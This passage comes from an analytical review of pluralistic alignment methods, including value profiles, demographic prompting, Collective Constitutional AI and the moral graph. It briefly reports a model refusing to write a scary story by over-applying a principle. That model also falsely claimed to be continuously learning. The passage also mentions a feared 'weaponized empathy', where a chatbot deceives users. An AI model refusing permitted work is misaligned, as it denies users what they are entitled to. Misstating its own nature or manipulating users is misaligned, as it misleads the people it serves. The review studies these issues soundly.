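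The researchers defend the filter by reporting that Qwen3-4B reached 47.9% with it and 46.5% when they instead kept divided groups and trained on the majority answer. However, they drew the test set of new demographic combinations from the same filtered data, so it also contains no groups known to be divided and can't show how well DVMap predicts the people the filter removed. Ignoring these people is also an odd choice for pluralistic alignment, which began partly as an objection to treating disagreement as noise.

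### Variation within groups

For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected Schwartz questionnaires and judgements about concrete situations from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On the questionnaire, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, nearly as much as the cultures differed from one another (0.354). Some of this within-culture variation is probably sampling error, because dividing fewer than 200 people per culture by age, region or ethnicity leaves small groups. Even so, a model given only someone's nationality lacks a good deal of information about that person's values.

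Adding demographics to a prompt doesn't ensure that a model uses them well. When Yao and colleagues had language models simulate members of these cultures, the simulated groups varied less than the real ones. The simulations also matched people aged 18 to 44 better than older people.

DVMap's sensitivity to demographics is hard to judge too. In 5,446 cases, Zhu and colleagues changed only a person's income, switching it between low and high. The trained model changed its answers about religion or trust less often than the untrained one. They see this as robustness, but they also found that income predicts some values better than country does. To tell whether the model is robust or underuses income, they would have to check how real respondents' answers differ with income.

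### When a profile fits the ratings but not the person

An advantage of a written profile is that Mara can read it and delete any statement she disagrees with, such as "Honesty matters more than comfort". The decoder's predictions should then change accordingly. To test this, Sorensen and colleagues gave Gemini two profiles and two sets of predictions and asked it to match them. It did so correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. Sorensen and colleagues chose the profiles with the most different predictions, which made the task easier. The result shows that the decoder responds sensibly to what a profile contains, but not that the profile describes the person accurately.

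Mara's three judgements also fit the profile "Flattery is a way of manipulating people". Both profiles predict that she would reject false praise for the poem, but they differ on whether she may tell a frightened child that an injection won't hurt, which is a lie but not flattery. The researchers acknowledge that several values can explain the same ratings and that the encoder may choose among them arbitrarily. Yao and colleagues found a real case. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first cared most about accuracy and the second about public safety and social order.

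Some of the published profiles are also poor descriptions of anyone's values. One from DICES lists sensitivity to harm "even if unintentional" but also includes "prioritizes intention over impact". Another includes "lack of awareness of subtle forms of toxicity", which is a criticism of the rater. Such phrases may help a decoder predict ratings, but few people would accept them as descriptions of their values.

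Even an accurate profile may not carry over to other situations. Yao and colleagues tested whether people's answers to the Schwartz questionnaire predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a concrete situation. The predictions were right in about 53% of cases, barely better than guessing, though errors by the language model that sorted the values people named into Schwartz's categories may have lowered this figure. People gave more weight to conformity than to self-direction in questions of law and social justice, but far more to self-direction in choices about their own lives. Sorensen and colleagues tested profiles only on the same kind of judgements used to build them, so their results don't show that a profile based on toxicity ratings would help a model advise someone about their marriage.

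They also left it to future research to ask people how well the profiles represent them. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, asked this about a different system, which mapped a person's values from about a month of casual conversations with a chatbot. Their 20 participants rated its accuracy 3.95 out of 5 on average. Some complained that it gave too much weight to whatever they had happened to mention, and one pointed out that it would portray someone who talks mostly about work mostly in terms of work. Compared with the participants' own questionnaire answers, the system overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. The high rating is encouraging but weak evidence of accuracy because, as the researchers note, a persuasive explanation can convince people even when it is wrong.

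### Privacy

The same 20 people rated their concern about companies using this technology to build value profiles at 4.10 out of 5. They often wanted an accurate picture for themselves but a say in what an employer or friend would see. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of someone to deceive or misdirect them.

Sorensen and colleagues recognise that people may not want a system to expose their values. They suggest letting people create their own profiles, for example through an interview, so that they decide what to reveal. Clusters also offer some protection because a system can store the number of a shared profile instead of a personal one, but it still needs some of a person's ratings to choose the profile. Sorensen and colleagues also argue that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by traits they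 did not choose, such as their country of birth.

Demographic descriptions can also be intrusive. DVMap's descriptions include religion, income and marital status, and the combination of attributes was unique for about two thirds of the survey samples. Anyone who knew these facts about a respondent could often have identified that person's answers.

### Which kind of pluralism each serves

Profiles are most useful for steerable pluralism when a person has already made judgements of the relevant kind and can correct the result. For a new user, demographics may be the only information available. They are at best a starting guess that the user's own statements should soon replace, and on questions like toxicity they are barely useful even for that.

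Developers can also use profiles for distributional pluralism by running the decoder on many of them and averaging the predictions. Sorensen and colleagues used this method to predict how often raters would agree about an item. The predictions correlated with real agreement but explained less than 20% of the variation, partly because only about five people had rated each item. The sample of profiles must also match the population, which is harder to ensure than a match on age or sex because no census records people's values.

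Developers could run DVMap on a demographically representative sample, but its training discourages variation within each group. Suppose 60% of a group approve of lying about the poem and 40% don't. A model that always answers "approve" gets an average reward of 0.60, while one that gives each answer as often as the group does gets only 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Even if the filter had kept the divided groups, this reward would have taught the model to leave out their minority answers. SubPOP's training on full distributions is better suited to representing variation within groups, though it would have few answers to learn from for groups as narrow as DVMap's.

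## Writing down what the public values

Value profiles and demographic descriptions help a model predict what people would say, but how people want a chatbot to behave is a separate question. Someone who tells her friends white lies may still want a chatbot to be truthful. Researchers in two projects asked the public this directly and stored the answers as text. One team turned widely accepted statements into rules for training a model. The other used a chatbot to interview people about their values and then asked which values were wiser.

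### From votes to a constitution

The first project builds on Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. The model produces two replies to a prompt, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle from the list, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." These choices replace human ratings in training the model to avoid harm.

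*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write the list in 2023. The two organisations recruited 1,002 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it, because pilots without this filter attracted too many useless submissions.

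The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 seed statements as examples, and each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The organisers then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and demands that a constitution can't meet, such as keeping the AI up to date with current events.

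Polis finds opinion groups from the votes alone. It places participants on a two-dimensional map that keeps the directions in which their votes differ most, then sorts them into groups with k-means clustering. Here it found two groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to 1,094, more than the reported number of participants, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

The organisers ranked statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated shares of each group that agree. Three invented statements show the effect:

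| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should tell the truth even when it hurts | 95% | 40% | 76% | 0.38 |
| The AI should soften bad news | 72% | 74% | 73% | 0.53 |
| The AI should be kind and honest | 92% | 90% | 91% | 0.83 |

A simple vote count would rank the first statement above the second, but group-aware consensus reverses the order because the smaller group mostly rejects the first.

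The organisers took statements from the top of the ranking down until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723, so only the third statement in the table would pass, and it is the least useful of the three for deciding what to tell a friend about her bad poem.

Finally, the organisers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became the principle quoted above. The finished public constitution has 75 principles.

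### What the public's principles changed

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. To see whether this mattered, Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution:

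| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The Elo scores come from people who chatted with two models at once and picked the better reply. A gap of 22 points means people would prefer the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time. The last measure is "harmlessness" in the paper's text but "harmfulness" in its table, so it is unclear which model did slightly better on it.

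The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a text doesn't give the answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the accessibility principle explains the comparatively large improvement on disability. That is plausible, but they trained only one model per constitution, and repeating the training with another random seed would show how much such scores vary by chance. The public model also tended to withhold opinions on subjective questions, which could help on a test where "I can't tell" is often the right answer.

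On OpinionQA, the public model matched the poll answers of every political group two to three percentage points less well than the other model did. The researchers think this is because it declined to answer more often. People can hold strong views on abortion and still want a chatbot to stay out of the argument, so a model built on the public's principles can match the public's opinions less well. Two of those principles are that a model should give information that "reflects all sides of a situation" and acknowledge more than one correct answer. These are close to Overton pluralism, and a model that followed them would fail a test of distributional pluralism.

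Some of the model's answers followed a principle too literally. It refused to write a very scary story, apparently because one principle is "Choose the response that is least scary." Whoever proposed the original statement may have meant only that AI itself shouldn't frighten people. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model answered that it was continuously learning and improving. This fits the principle about learning from mistakes but misleads users, because the model's weights stay fixed while they talk to it.

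These examples suggest that the constitution affected the model, but they don't measure how well the model follows each principle. Huang and colleagues had no such measure, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that the question was still unanswered a year later.

### A value as a list of things to notice

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that Polis collects arbitrary comments instead of values. One of the public constitution's principles, "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", is uncontroversial but too vague for a model to apply.

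They take their own definition of a value from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A value is a criterion that people use to make choices and that matters to them for its own sake. When you choose a time to talk to your friend about her poem, you might check that she is free and that the two of you can speak openly. Her being free is only a practical condition, but speaking openly may express something you value about the friendship.

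The researchers store each value as a "values card", a title with a list of things a person attends to when choosing by that value. A card about the poem might read:

**Helping her write better**
- lines that already work, so that she can build on them
- signs that she wants criticism and can use it
- the difference between what she meant and what a reader will understand

A card is more specific than the word "honesty". The paper gives three cards that could all be called "honesty". One is about paying attention to doubts about one's own claims, another to how the listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether one's words feel authentic.

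To collect the cards, GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT and said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. One question came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another came from the parent of a boy who wouldn't do his homework, and the third was about the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January 2021. If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good the rule protects, when the person had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. GPT-4 also merged cards that it judged to express the same value, which left 85.

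### A graph of three values

The cards still don't show which value should guide a reply. To compare values, Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write short stories in which someone moves from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. By "wiser", the researchers mean that the new value makes the old one unnecessary in that context, either by clarifying what was important about it or by balancing it with something else. If a majority said yes, the two values were linked in the "moral graph".

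Suppose the context is "when a friend shows you her work". Participants judge that a person becomes wiser by moving from "sparing her feelings" to "telling her the truth", and wiser again by moving from that to "helping her write better". No story compares the first value with the third. The researchers rank values with PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, in which a link counts for more if it comes from a highly ranked page. In its usual form, each value passes 85% of its score to the values judged wiser than it, or to all the values if none was judged wiser. The remaining 15% is always shared equally among all the values.

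| Value | Links from less wise values | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing her feelings | 0 | 0.18 |
| Telling her the truth | 1 | 0.34 |
| Helping her write better | 1 | 0.47 |

Counting links would leave the last two values tied, but PageRank ranks "helping her write better" first because the value it improves on was itself an improvement on another value.

This lets a value rise even if few people proposed it. Klingefjord and colleagues found that "informed autonomy" was the most common value in the 60 interviews where a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. As they added more participants' judgements, it rose to the top by PageRank but slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes. They take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without naming experts in advance. The result is promising but concerns a single value, which came up in 22% of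 those interviews, or about 13 people.

When people don't rank two values against each other, PageRank can give one of them a low score even though nobody judged it less wise than any other value. In the homework scenario, participants judged "igniting curiosity" wiser than "inspiring discipline", but judged neither curiosity nor "fostering a healthy family environment" wiser than the other. If these were the only three values in a context, curiosity would score 0.48, while discipline and family would score 0.26 each.

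### What the participants thought

In the follow-up survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had a fair position in the graph. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% had gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also ran two Polis consultations with 300 people each, and the moral graph got higher ratings on every question they compared.

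These ratings are a strength, but several things other than the graph could have produced them. A chatbot that spends a quarter of an hour asking about your life and then reflects your values back to you may make you feel represented, whatever happens to your answers afterwards. Accepting a position as fair also doesn't mean agreeing that the winning value is wiser, although an appendix to the paper describes the 89% that way. The participants couldn't judge the outcome that matters most, because nobody had yet trained a model on the graph.

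Political theorists distinguish adding up people's views, as in an election, from deliberation, in which people exchange reasons and may change their minds. Polis mostly adds up views. Participants can respond to each other's statements only by voting, and Huang and colleagues say that discussion might produce a more considered result. Participants in the moral graph didn't meet either, but the stories gave them reasons to consider. GPT-4 wrote those reasons, whereas members of a citizens' assembly hear them from one another.

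### Disagreement and minority views

Collective Constitutional AI requires much more than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that it is a kind of majority rule. To reach the cutoff, a statement needs about 85% agreement in both groups, or at least 72% in one if the other is unanimous. The smaller group could therefore block any statement if just over 28% of its members declined to agree.

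But the rule protects only minorities that are large and distinctive enough for Polis to identify as a group. Suppose members of a small religion make up 12% of each opinion group and all reject a statement that everyone else accepts. Its score is 0.88 × 0.88 ≈ 0.77, which is high enough to be included. A minority can also fail to get a principle it needs, because a "pass" from people who don't care lowers the score just as a "disagree" does. The principle about disability shows that a majority will sometimes support such a principle anyway. For privacy reasons, Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group, so their results don't show how any particular minority fared.

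The two methods differ most when people want opposite things. One Polis statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups, so the constitution contains no guidance on how to weigh individual rights against the common good. Its principles are also unranked. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and acknowledged that these need "much more human input and care".

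Klingefjord and colleagues try to resolve conflicts before leaving anything out. Two values may apply in different contexts, or both sides may accept a third value as wiser, as in the example of advice that helps the friend write better. When neither works, which they say happens about 4% of the time, the graph makes no recommendation. Trying to resolve conflicts is more useful to a model that has to answer a particular person. But the approach depends on the claim that many moral conflicts are illusions created by slogans, which is doubtful for abortion. Someone who thinks abortion kills a person disagrees with the other side about what is permissible, and a list of what she attends to when making choices can omit that disagreement without resolving it.

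### Who edits the public's words?

Both projects needed someone to rewrite what people had said. In Collective Constitutional AI, three researchers independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by consensus. They changed the wording as little as they could and published the data so that others could check their choices. Merging also affects training, because if the model draws on each principle equally often, six statements against causing harm would have six times the influence of one. The researchers merged similar statements because people may repeat an idea without having seen the earlier version. That is a fair reason, though repetition may also show what people care about most.

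The seed statements are a bigger concern, although Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that 21 seeds among 275 statements made a material difference. At least nine of the 75 final principles repeat a seed almost word for word, including those on torture, racism and threats to humanity. Five of those nine seeds came from Anthropic's constitution, so some of the 50% overlap between the two documents came from the seeds. Participants did vote for these statements, and many would probably have proposed something similar. Running the process again with different seeds would show how much the seeds matter.

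GPT-4 does most of the editing in the moral graph. The paper includes an interview with a woman who said that abortion is murder. Under her card, "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not support other religions and finally accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". The chatbot had assured her that the card was specific to her and would not guide interactions with all users, even though the project aimed to build a shared guide for models. Neither her condition nor her view of abortion appears on the card. Klingefjord and colleagues count the loss of "ideological" content as an advantage because it makes the graph harder to sway with slogans, but this participant's view was more than a slogan, and she had explained it at length.

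### When "wiser" leads in a circle

Each person's judgements can be consistent while the majority's are not. Suppose three people rank the values in the poem graph from most to least wise:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Helping her write better | Telling her the truth | Sparing her feelings |
| Ben | Telling her the truth | Sparing her feelings | Helping her write better |
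| Chloe | Sparing her feelings | Helping her write better | Telling her the truth |

Two of the three put truth above sparing her feelings, two put helping above truth, and two put sparing her feelings above helping. The links form a circle, so PageRank gives every value the same score, 0.33. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century, and asking which value is wiser instead of which one people prefer doesn't remove it.

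Klingefjord and colleagues reply that they found only one small cycle, whose links they ignored. They expect cycles mainly where one side can win only if the other loses, and suggest using voting or separate personalised models in those cases. They also say more research is needed to test whether judgements of wisdom carry over from one link to the next.

Finding only one cycle is weak evidence that the values have a consistent order, because the graph has so few links that there was little chance of finding more. Eighty-five values form 3,570 possible pairs, and the graph's 100 links cover less than 3% of them. GPT-4 also wrote each story to make the move from one value to another look like a gain in wisdom, so participants who found a story persuasive may have been agreeing with GPT-4's choice of direction. The researchers acknowledge this risk of model bias and hope to replace the stories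 with real ones from participants. They could also check for it by writing an equally persuasive story for the opposite move. If majorities approved of both moves, the link would be weak evidence of which value is wiser.

### Did developers use the results?

Anthropic trained a research model on the whole public constitution but did not replace Claude's constitution with it. The company did adopt at least one new principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, according to its March 2024 model card for Claude 3. OpenAI's programme for democratic inputs to AI supported the moral graph, but the 2024 paper does not describe any use of the graph in a product.

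OpenAI has since used public input to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported a fuller study. The fuller study involved about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible replies to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their choices. All of them could read English, so the sample left out most of the world's population.

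A language model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of replies, random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which may have influenced how it interpreted the Spec.

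Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical. According to a secondary summary, *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update*, the company clarified its rules on political content for a broad audience, declined to allow political content tailored to particular groups and postponed a decision on erotica. There is a reasonable case for such a veto, because a participant who ranks four replies to one prompt isn't thinking about what happens when millions of people can request targeted political messages. But the veto also means that the public had only an advisory role, and that the company had the most discretion on issues where it disagreed with the public.

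In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said that the company was still investing in collective alignment. In the 2025 study, OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, though this step would be fairly easy to add. It acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what participants meant.
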